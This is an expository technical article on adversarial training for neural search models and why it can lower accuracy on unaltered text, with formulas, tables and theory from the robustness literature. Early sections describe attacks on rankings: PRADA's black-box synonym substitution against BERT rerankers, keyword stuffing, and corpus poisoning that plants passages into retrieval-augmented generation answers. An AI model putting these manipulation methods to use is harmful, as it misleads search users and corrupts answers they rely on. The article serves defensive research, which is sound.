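# Adversarial training of neural search models and its cost in accuracy

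## Neural search models, attacks on rankings, and how the trade-off is measured

A neural search model is a neural network that estimates how well a document answers a query, so that a search engine can list the best documents first. These models usually rank text better than older word-matching formulas, but they are easy to mislead. Swapping a few words of a web page for synonyms can often raise it in the results while hardly changing its meaning. In adversarial training, the main remedy, engineers alter documents in this way and add them to the training data. The resulting model is harder to fool but tends to rank unaltered documents a little less well. The apparent size of this loss depends a good deal on what one measures.

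### From query to ranked list

Most neural search runs in two stages, because the most accurate models are too slow to run on a whole collection. A retriever picks perhaps a hundred or a thousand candidates out of millions of documents, and a slower, more accurate reranker then puts them in their final order. A common choice of retriever is BM25, an older, non-neural formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight.

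Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built a neural retriever, or dense retrieval model, out of two copies of BERT, a language model that Google had pre-trained on large amounts of text. One copy, $E_Q$, turns the question into a vector of 768 numbers. The other, $E_P$, does the same for a passage, and the relevance score is the dot product of the two:

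$$s(q,d)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(d)$$

The passage encoder doesn't take the question as input, so the system can compute the vectors of all 21 million Wikipedia passages once and store them. At search time it encodes only the question and looks up the nearest vectors. On a set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25.

A reranker, or neural ranking model, loses that saving because it needs a full pass through the network for every pair of query and passage. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) fed the query and one passage into BERT as a single text, so the network could compare every word of one with every word of the other. The network output the probability that the passage was relevant, and they used this to sort BM25's top 1,000 passages. The score on the standard measure, explained below, rose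 from 16.7 to 36.5 out of 100.

### What training rewards

Both kinds of model learn from examples that consist of a query $q$, a relevant passage $d^+$ and some irrelevant passages $d^-_1,\dots,d^-_n$. Karpukhin and colleagues minimised this loss:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s(q,d^-_j)}}$$

The fraction is the relevant passage's share of the total, and the loss is near zero when that share is near one. Suppose the relevant passage scores 3 and two irrelevant ones score 1 and 0. The share is then 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If an attacker rewrites the passage that scored 1 so that it also scores 3, the share drops to 0.49 and the loss rises to 0.72.

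People who work on retrievers call this a contrastive loss. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the same expression for rerankers in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* and call it pairwise. (Their method, PIAT, adds a second loss that penalises changes in the ranking.) The hinge loss, $\max(0,\ \beta-s(q,d^+)+s(q,d^-))$, is also pairwise, and is zero once the relevant passage scores at least $\beta$ higher than the other passage. Nogueira and Cho instead trained their reranker to label each passage separately as relevant or not.

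The choice of irrelevant passages also matters. Karpukhin and colleagues used the passages that belonged to the other questions in the same training batch, plus one "hard" negative per question, which is a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that does not contain the answer. Whichever passages are used, standard training only teaches the model to rank the relevant passage above those particular texts as they stand. It does not directly constrain the score of an irrelevant passage that someone has rewritten.

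### Who attacks a ranking

Website owners have a motive to rewrite their pages, since a higher place in the results brings more visitors. The trade that helps them do this is called search engine optimization. Some of it improves pages within the search engine's rules, while "black-hat" optimization exploits flaws in the ranking method. One crude black-hat technique is keyword stuffing. The tutorial *Robust Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hotel page that repeats "best resort" three times in a row to catch people who search for a resort in Washington.

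Spam filters are good at catching such pages, but less good at catching pages altered with synonyms. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defined this kind of attack as a task, the word substitution ranking attack (WSRA). The attacker takes a document that already appears in the list for some query and tries to make it rank higher by replacing a limited number of words without changing the meaning.

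Wu and colleagues assumed a black-box setting, in which the attacker sees only the order of the results, not the model's parameters or scores. (In a white-box setting, the attacker sees everything.) Their attack, PRADA, first trains a stand-in model on ranked lists returned by the target model, treating the top result as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. It uses the stand-in's gradients to find the words that most affect a document's score. It then tries synonyms for those words one at a time, keeping a swap only if the document rises in the target's ranking.

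PRADA was tested against a BERT reranker on 200 queries from each of two collections, with nine documents per query, one from each block of ten between ranks 11 and 100. It raised the rank of 91.4% of the attacked passages and 96.7% of the longer web documents. It changed 7.8% of the words in a passage, or four or five words in an average passage of 58. Stuffing passages with query terms raised 99.5% of them, but this is easy to detect. On the web documents, a spam detector flagged between 81% and 99% of the stuffed texts, depending on its threshold, and between 7% and 19% of PRADA's. Human judges took 85% of PRADA's documents for unaltered ones, compared with 88% of the documents that really were unaltered.

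A newer motive comes from retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers a question from passages a retriever has fetched. Anyone who can get a passage into the collection, for instance by editing a wiki or publishing a page that a crawler picks up, may get its content into the answer, and the user may never look at the passage.

The planted passage differs from the reworded web page in what the attacker changes, and this has consequences for defence:

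- Changing a document moves one existing candidate, and a word substitution attack does so for one chosen query.
- Changing a query shifts the scores of all candidates together. Usually nobody intends harm here, because the change is a typing error or an unusual phrasing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey from 2025, therefore class misspelled queries as unfamiliar data and not as attacks.
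- Adding a passage, or corpus poisoning, puts a new competitor into the collection. A dense retriever computes the passage's vector without regard to any query, so one planted vector can lie close to many queries at once. A reranker meets the passage only if the retriever has let it through.

According to the survey, researchers have mostly attacked the two stages separately. A successful attack on a reranker therefore shows what happens to a document already among the candidates, but not whether the retriever would still select the altered version.

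### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the following form, written here for an image classifier with $n$ training examples:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta,\ y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $y_i$ its correct label, $\theta$ the parameters of the network and $L$ the loss. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the largest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed change while the network is held fixed. The sum, divided by $n$, averages these worst-case losses over the training data. The outer minimum represents the defender, who chooses parameters to make that average as small as possible. In practice, training alternates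 between attacking the current network and training it on the altered inputs.

If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ makes the network give a wrong answer. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, and it depends on the inner search finding the worst case. For images, the search seems to do this fairly well. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers.

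With text the inner search is harder. Liu and colleagues define the perturbation set of a document $d$ with $M$ words as every version in which at most $\epsilon M$ words have given way to synonyms:

$$\mathbb{B}(d,\epsilon)=\left\{d' : \frac{\lVert d'-d\rVert_0}{\lVert d\rVert}\le\epsilon\right\}$$

where $\lVert d'-d\rVert_0$ counts the changed words and $\lVert d\rVert$ is the length of the document. Words do not vary continuously as pixels nearly do, so one cannot simply follow a gradient from one version to the next. Nor can one try them all. Twenty words with five synonyms each already allow $6^{20}$ versions, or almost four quadrillion. A greedy search such as PRADA has to stand in for the true maximum, and a model that withstands it may still fall to a better search.

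The simplest method, vanilla adversarial training, also follows the formula only loosely. It trains the model on both the original examples and adversarially altered ones, using the ordinary ranking loss.

### How ranking differs from classification

A classifier labels each input independently, so an attack on one photograph cannot change the label of another. In a ranked list, every position depends on all the scores. When an attack lifts a document from rank 50 to rank 3, the 47 documents it passes each drop one place, although the attack did not alter them. A document's score can also rise a good deal without changing its rank if the next score up is far away.

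Ranking positions also differ in importance. Clicks fall off steeply down the page, as the survey points out, so a swap between ranks 1 and 2 affects users but one between ranks 81 and 82 hardly does. An attack can therefore succeed only slightly, or in a way no user would notice, and these differences can't be seen from a single success rate.

### The test collections

The usual test bed is *MS MARCO* (2016), a collection of 1,010,916 anonymized questions from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing, with 8,841,823 passages from about 3.6 million web documents. It is large enough to train neural models, but on average only about one passage per query is marked as relevant. Other passages may answer the question just as well, and a model that ranks one of them first gets no credit for doing so.

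*Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) gives an idea of how much missing labels matter. TREC is a series of shared evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST, whose assessors graded results for 43 queries per task from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The top system for whole documents had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.49 by the MS MARCO labels and 0.96 by NIST's, so much of its apparent shortfall came from missing labels. NIST's labels are better, but they cover so few queries that a single relevant result slipping from first to second place lowers the average by 0.012, which is more than some of the losses in accuracy at issue in adversarial training.

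Both collections draw on the same pool of web text. In *BEIR*, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) assembled 18 datasets from nine retrieval tasks, including tweets, biomedical papers and fact-checking, to test models on text they had not been trained on. They found that a model's score on the dataset it was trained on was a poor predictor of its score on others, and that dense retrievers often did worse than BM25. A defence that does not reduce accuracy on MS MARCO could therefore still reduce it on other text, and only a test of this kind would reveal the loss.

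### Scores before and after an attack

The most common measure of ranking quality on MS MARCO is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each query one takes the rank of the first relevant passage, inverts it, and averages over the set of queries $Q$:

$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_q}$$

In MRR@10, a query scores zero if no relevant passage ranks in the top ten. Changes near the top of the ranking affect the score much more than changes further down. If the first relevant passage falls from rank 1 to rank 2, the query's score drops by 0.5, whereas a fall from rank 9 to rank 10 lowers it by 0.011.

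MRR cannot tell a perfect answer from a barely relevant one. For graded labels, both the TREC track and BEIR use normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Each document contributes its grade $g_i$, discounted by its rank $i$, and one divides the sum by the sum for the best possible order:

$$\mathrm{nDCG@}k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{ideal\ DCG@}k},\qquad \mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

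Researchers measure an attack by scoring the same model on two versions of each candidate list. Clean MRR is the score on the original candidates, and robust MRR is the score after the attacker has altered some of them. Liu and colleagues, following Wu and colleagues, attack nine passages per query, all from below rank 10.

Two further measures track changes in document positions, regardless of relevance. For rerankers, attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked documents that rise in the ranking, even by one place. Location square deviation (LSD) measures how far documents' positions differ, on average, between the original list and the attacked one. A robust model has low values on both.

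Suppose a query has 100 candidates and the only relevant passage is at rank 2, so its reciprocal rank is 0.5. An attacker alters nine lower-ranked passages and seven of them rise, for a success rate of 7/9, or 78%. Three of the seven overtake the relevant passage, which falls to rank 5, and the reciprocal rank after the attack (the robust score) is 0.2. The other four stay below the relevant passage and do not affect this score. If those four had not moved, the success rate would have been 33%, but the robust score would still have been 0.2. The measured loss also depends on the quality metric. The same fall from rank 2 to rank 5 reduces the reciprocal rank by 60% but reduces nDCG by 39%, from 0.63 to 0.39.

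Studies of corpus poisoning define attack success rate differently, as the share of queries for which at least one planted passage appears in the top $k$ results. They count queries because a planted passage has no earlier rank from which to rise. With $k=10$, the single query in the example counts as a success, so the rate is 100% instead of the 78% given by the first definition. The corpus-poisoning definition can also give the lower rate. An attack that moves every target from rank 95 to rank 90 has a success rate of 100% under the first definition and 0% under the second. Rates under the two definitions are not comparable, and a difference between two systems' reported rates may be due entirely to the definitions used.

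### Why a small gap is not enough

It is tempting to fold the clean and the attacked score into one number, and the 2025 survey does this in its formal definition. Let $\mathcal{R}_M(f;\mathcal{D},K)$ be the average score of model $f$ on test data $\mathcal{D}$ by some measure $M$ of the top $K$ results. The model is $\delta$-robust if

$$\left|\mathcal{R}_M(f;\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}},K)-\mathcal{R}_M(f;\mathcal{D}'_{\text{test}},K)\right|\le\delta$$

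where $\mathcal{D}'_{\text{test}}$ is the test data with the adversarial documents put in, and $\delta$ is whatever loss the application can bear. The definition captures stability at the top of the list, which is what users care about. But it looks only at the difference between two scores, and a poor model can keep that difference small. A model that ignored the text and shuffled the candidates at random would have an expected gap of zero.

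This happens with real systems too. Liu and colleagues' paper on perturbation-invariant training reports these MRR@10 scores for a BERT reranker on MS MARCO under word substitution. CertDR is a defence with a mathematical proof of stability.

| Training | Clean | Attacked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 0.061 |
| Vanilla adversarial | 0.374 | 0.345 | 0.029 |
| CertDR | 0.320 | 0.303 | 0.018 |

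With $\delta=0.02$, only CertDR counts as robust, so someone choosing by the gap alone would pick it, even though it gives worse results under attack than either other model. Even its clean score is slightly below the undefended model's score under attack (0.3202 against 0.3225 before rounding).

The survey instead asks for high effectiveness alongside robustness, and its list of measures for defences gives clean and robust MRR separately. Separate scores show the trade-off directly. Compared with standard training, vanilla adversarial training here lowers clean MRR by 0.009 and raises MRR under attack by 0.023. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If attacked lists like these made up a share $p$ of all searches, the two models would have the same average MRR at about $p=0.28$, and below that share the undefended model would serve users better on average.

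## Why adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean inputs

Vanilla adversarial training lowered the BERT reranker's clean MRR by only 0.009. Image classifiers often lose far more accuracy on clean inputs. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, compared standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. After standard training, the network labelled 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 0.8% once an attacker had slightly changed the pixels. After adversarial training, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%.

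Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of those eight points of clean accuracy. Adversarial training may keep the model from using cues that are useful but easy to fake. It may need more examples than standard training does, or it may teach wrong answers because some changes assumed to be harmless alter the correct answer. Others argue that the loss is avoidable and that training methods aren't good enough yet. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. All of these results are about classifiers, mostly of images, and apply to search only by analogy.

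### Features that are useful but fragile

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, described a simple world in which the conflict is unavoidable. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

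The strong feature $x_1$ matches the label with probability $p$. Each weak feature is shifted towards the label by a small amount $\eta$ and has noise with a standard deviation of 1. With $d=10{,}000$ weak features and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature predicts the right label about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time because the noise mostly cancels out. If $p$ is 0.95, a classifier can't do much better than 95% without relying on the weak features.

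An attacker who can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, hardly changes the strong feature, since its values are $+1$ and $-1$. But the same attacker can move the average of the weak features from about 0.03 on the correct side of zero to about 0.03 on the wrong side, and a classifier that relies on that average is then right 0.1% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this. If its standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then against such an attacker

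$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p=0.95$ and $\delta=0.01$, the right-hand side is $19\times 0.01=0.19$, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack.

To see why, consider inputs whose strong feature is $-1$ while the weak ones lean positive. Without an attack, these are mostly positive examples whose strong feature happens to be wrong, which is true of 5% of positive examples. Under attack, negative examples whose strong feature is right (95% of negative examples) end up with exactly the same distribution. A classifier has no way to tell the two groups apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. If it errs on 1% of positive examples, it can get at most a fifth of the first group wrong, so it gets at most a fifth of the second group right, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. (Making the permitted errors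 on other inputs would gain it even less.)

The cap on robust accuracy rises quickly as clean accuracy falls, from 76% at 96% clean accuracy to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both. Adversarial training produces that classifier, at least for the linear models that Tsipras and colleagues analysed, and so lowers clean accuracy from over 99% to 95%. More data would not raise the cap, because the proof holds even for a classifier with full knowledge of the distribution.

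A later paper, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), contains a similar theorem for simplified versions of the architecture behind BERT. Except in one special case, adversarial training lowers their standard accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data. But the loss depends heavily on how strict the robustness requirement is. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares the best robust accuracy of linear classifiers with their best standard accuracy, again on Gaussian data. The gap remains if the classifier must withstand every allowed change. If it may fail on some fixed share of the changes, however small, the gap shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows, because in high dimensions a random change almost never points in the damaging direction. By analogy, a search engine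 that only had to cope with ordinary rewording might lose very little accuracy. This would not hold for a defence against an attacker like PRADA, which looks for the damaging synonyms.

In a search engine, the strong feature would be whether the passage answers the query, and the weak features would be its many small word choices. For example, passages that answer medical questions may use clinical terms slightly more often than passages that don't. A reranker can combine hundreds of such cues, and a synonym attack can reverse some of them. The attacker in the theorem changes every weak feature at once, but PRADA changed only four or five words in an average passage. Because most of the cues stay intact, the theorem's cap no longer follows, and the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness is probably milder than in the example.

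### Too few examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that form overlapping clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. The coordinates of $\theta^*$ are about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate is about $d^{1/4}$, or 10 when $d$ is 10,000. A single example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% standard accuracy. If an attacker may shift every coordinate by $\varepsilon$, the learner needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples (unless $\varepsilon$ is tiny), and no algorithm can succeed with far fewer.

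The reason is easiest to see for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If it learns from only one example, its weights are mostly noise, but the resulting errors largely cancel out on an unaltered input. An attacker can prevent this by shifting each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, which depends on the sign of its weight. This changes the total by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in the weights only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so it takes many examples to make the attack harmless.

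This explains poor accuracy under attack better than it explains poor accuracy on clean inputs. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network learned to label its training images correctly even under attack, but it correctly labelled only 47% of attacked test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also reports that the difficulty lies in generalising from the training data. Neither result by itself implies that clean accuracy must fall.

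Raghunathan and colleagues showed how accuracy on clean inputs can fall even if every added example has the right answer and the model could learn the true rule. In a small version of their example, the true rule is $y=x_1+x_3$, and a linear model trains on the single example $(0,0,1)$, for which $y=1$. Of the many rules that fit this example, training selects the one with the smallest weights, $(0,0,1)$, which misses the contribution of $x_1$ but correctly ignores $x_2$. Now add the example $(1,1,0)$ with its correct answer, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$. The first weight has improved, but the second, which was right, is now wrong. If $x_2$ has ten times the mean square of $x_1$ in typical inputs and the features are uncorrelated, the squared error rises from 1 to 2.75, in units of the mean square of $x_1$.

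With enough varied examples, the learner has no freedom left to guess wrongly, and the problem disappears. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as the training set grew. But Tsipras and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. Adversarial training *improved* clean accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and lowered it only as they added data. The kind of pixel change doesn't explain the difference, since Tsipras and colleagues got similar results with the kind that Raghunathan and colleagues used. Raghunathan and colleagues also mention theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which the gap under a weak attacker first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. If that pattern holds more widely, both findings could be correct for different ranges of training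 set size.

Labels are expensive, so Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, which adds cheaper, unlabelled images to the training data. A network trained in the standard way labelled 500,000 of these images, and a second network then trained on them and on the originally labelled images, with and without adversarial changes.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
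|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| *With the same unlabelled images added:* | | |
| Standard self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Consistency loss only | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Robust self-training does better than plain adversarial training on both counts. However, the fair comparison on clean images is with the standard model that had the same extra images, and robust self-training is 4.6 points less accurate than that model. More data therefore removed a bit less than half of the original 7.9-point gap. The row above robust self-training is also relevant to search. That method used the extra images only to train the network to give the same output before and after a change, and its clean accuracy was lower than with no extra images. To keep clean accuracy up, the second network also had to match the standard model's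 labels on the unaltered images.

In search, the equivalent would be to have an undefended reranker score many unlabelled query-passage pairs and train the robust model to reproduce those scores. Unlabelled pairs are much easier to get than labelled ones, but some additional data may reduce robustness. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses a simplified model to study examples so close to the other class that an allowed change can move them into it. In that model, adversarial training on more of these examples raises clean accuracy on similar examples but lowers robust accuracy.

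### Changes that alter the right answer

Raghunathan and colleagues' analysis assumes that the attacker's changes don't change the right answer. They give synonym replacement as an example of such a change, but the assumption is often false.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways to fool a classifier. The usual attack exploits excessive sensitivity by altering an input so that the model's output changes but the right answer doesn't. The reverse attack changes the right answer without changing the output, which exploits excessive invariance. A model that must give one answer for everything within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an input is safe from the first attack within that distance, but if some of those neighbours belong to another class, it will misclassify them.

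Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with MNIST. They edited 50 digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, until the digits looked like different ones. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The researchers tested a model mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate under any change of this size, and it agreed with the judges on only 12% of the edited images. They also tested it on 100 images altered by an automatic method, which changed the digit people saw less often. The model matched the original labels on 96% of these images and the judges' labels on 63%. The proof behind the guarantee was correct, but it relied on the assumption that the original label still applied.

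A distance measure aligned with the task would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that constructing one is as hard as the classification task itself. They call a distance aligned if, for any input, everything in the same class is closer than anything in another class. With such a distance, one could classify any new input perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

Something similar happens with text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested models that read two sentences together, as in reranking, and judge whether the first implies the second. They trained the models with SAFER, a method that substitutes randomly chosen synonyms, then attacked them by replacing one word in each pair with an antonym, which should usually change the answer. The table gives the results for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

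| Training | Clean accuracy | Fooled by synonyms | Fooled by antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| A2T (adversarial training) | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| Balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made the model much less sensitive to synonyms, but also more likely to miss antonyms. Chen and colleagues' "balanced" method pulls a sentence's internal representation towards that of its synonym version and pushes it away from that of its antonym version. It keeps most of the clean accuracy and handles antonyms far better, but loses most of the protection against synonyms. A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training, protected the model moderately well and hardly affected its response to antonyms, so not every kind of training on synonyms causes excessive invariance.

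Synonym lists also contain plain mistakes. Chen and colleagues give the example of a substitution that turns "race" into "competition" in "the whole race of human kind". In search, relevance also depends on the query, so a perturbation set defined by the document alone can't be harmless for all queries. Replacing "vitamin D deficiency" with "vitamin D insufficiency" makes no difference to someone looking for foods that contain the vitamin. But many doctors use the two words for different blood levels, so the same swap ruins a passage for someone who wants to know which level counts as a deficiency.

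Missing labels can also lower accuracy on clean inputs. Some of the low-ranked passages that training treats as irrelevant do answer the query. When an attack raises one of them, adversarial training teaches the model to push it back down, which is a mistake even if every synonym preserves the passage's meaning.

Tramèr and colleagues, whose results mostly concern altered images, point out that a model can be far too invariant without losing any accuracy on the ordinary test set if that set contains no examples in the affected region. This can happen with MNIST because its digits are tidy. A collection of nearly nine million web passages surely contains many that differ by one decisive word, but the resulting mistakes may not show up in a test with one labelled passage per query. Clean MRR could therefore understate the harm from excessive invariance.

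### Can a model be both accurate and robust?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) disputed that real data require a trade-off between the two. They measured how close images from different classes are to each other. In CIFAR-10, every test image differs from every training image of another class by at least 0.220 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while attackers in standard experiments may change each pixel by at most 0.031. In the other three image sets they examined, the differences between classes were also well above the attack limit, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images.

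If any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, an accurate and robust classifier must exist. One such classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible example. It labels unaltered inputs correctly because each is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from any other. An attacker who moves an input by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the label stays correct. The example that Tsipras and colleagues used has no such gap between classes, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak ones can take any value.

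But knowing that this classifier exists isn't enough to train it, because it requires the distance to every possible image of a cat, including those nobody has seen. Yang and colleagues looked for the obstacle in practice and found that robust networks generalise badly. With adversarial training, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 99.8% on the training set but 83.5% on the test set, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for standard training. They then tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On photographs of house numbers, it raised the clean accuracy of one robust method from 92.4% to 95.2%, against 96.7% for standard training. On CIFAR-10 it helped much less, and the best robust model was still more than seven points behind standard training. These results support the claim that the training methods cause part of the loss of accuracy, but they don't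 show that the methods cause all of it.

Two theoretical papers from late 2026 do not assume a gap between classes. Both compare robust classifiers with the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on unaltered inputs. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved that with a flexible enough family of classifiers, the distance between the robust and Bayes boundaries is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners. They attribute earlier proofs of a sharp conflict to model families that are too simple. Large neural networks seem to be flexible enough, but the version of the theorem for finite data requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. For $\varepsilon=0.1$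 and only ten features, that is at least $10^{15}$ examples, whereas BERT represents a passage with 768 numbers.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) derives an error that remains even when the learner knows the distribution. It arises, for example, when the right label in a small pocket of width $h$ differs from that of its surroundings. A classifier can either ignore the pocket and mislabel the inputs inside it, or respect the pocket and let an attacker with reach $r$ push inputs across its edges. The smaller of the two errors is about $\min\{h^{\beta+1},\,r\}$, where $\beta$ describes how smoothly the probability of a label changes from place to place. The paper also identifies attack strengths at which no method can learn as fast as possible both on clean data and under attack. In search, a pocket might be a single passage with the correct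 dose of a drug among many near-copies with outdated doses. Treating all these passages alike would make a search model robust, but it would then fail to rank the correct passage above the others.

These results are consistent with those of Yang and colleagues, who assumed that the classes are well separated. Whether that assumption holds depends on the data. It is plausible for photographs of cats and trucks but looks doubtful for relevant and irrelevant passages, since one word or digit can decide whether a passage answers a question, and the attacker may change several words. One could check this by counting, for each query, the fewest allowed substitutions that turn a relevant passage into an irrelevant one.

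### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack, or robust error, into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lies close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to flip the answer. For Raghunathan and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 model, the robust error of 99.2% consists of 4.8% natural and 94.4% boundary error. Adversarial training raised the natural error to 12.7% and reduced the boundary error to 41.5%.

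The equation sorts errors into two groups and does not prove that one term must rise when the other falls. It holds for every classifier, including the one that Yang and colleagues constructed, for which both terms are zero. The two terms conflict only if no available classifier makes both small, which depends on the data and the model family.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues gave an example of a real conflict between accuracy and robustness. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive on successive stretches of width $\epsilon$, which is also how far the attacker may move an input. The classifier with the correct label everywhere has no natural error, but an attacker can defeat it on every input. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower robust error. The conflict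 arises because they chose an $\epsilon$ large enough for the attacker to move any input into a stretch where the other label is correct. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in edited digits.

The practical result of the decomposition was a training method, TRADES, with one loss term for each kind of error:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big)+\max_{X'\in\mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)}\phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

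Here $f(X)$ is a score whose sign gives the predicted label, $Y$ is the true label, and $\phi$ is a loss, such as the hinge loss, that shrinks as its argument grows. The first term is small if the score for the original input has the correct sign. The second is small if the score keeps its sign for every altered version $X'$, whether or not that sign is correct. On altered inputs, vanilla adversarial training trains the model to predict the true label, whereas TRADES trains it to keep the label it predicted for the original input. A small $\lambda$ gives the second term more weight.

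This made the trade-off adjustable. As Zhang, Xing and colleagues raised $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% and accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but increased accuracy under attack by only 6.0 points. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range. With a larger network and $1/\lambda=1$, TRADES reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Since both figures improved, some of the older method's drop in accuracy must have come from its loss function.

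### What to expect in search

Each explanation implies something different about which remedy should restore a reranker's clean accuracy.

| If the cost comes from | More training data | A better loss | A narrower perturbation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile but useful cues | No lasting help | Chooses a point on the trade-off | Helps, as more cues become safe to use |
| Too few examples | Removes it in the end | Helps if it keeps the model close to an accurate one on clean text | Helps, as fewer examples are needed |
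| Changes that alter relevance | Doesn't help if the added pairs have the same fault | Helps only if it can detect such changes | Removes it, if only harmless changes remain |
| Weak training methods | Helps the model generalise | Removes it, with better training generally | Makes the task easier but isn't necessary |

The middle column applies to losses that penalize differences between the rankings before and after a change. Liu and colleagues built their perturbation-invariant method on a ranking version of the decomposition above. Like the second term of TRADES, such a loss doesn't use relevance labels. This is an advantage on MS MARCO, where many labels are missing, because the extra loss doesn't push down an unlabeled passage that answers the query. But if a substitution changes whether a passage is relevant, the loss still favors the old order and can reinforce the resulting error.

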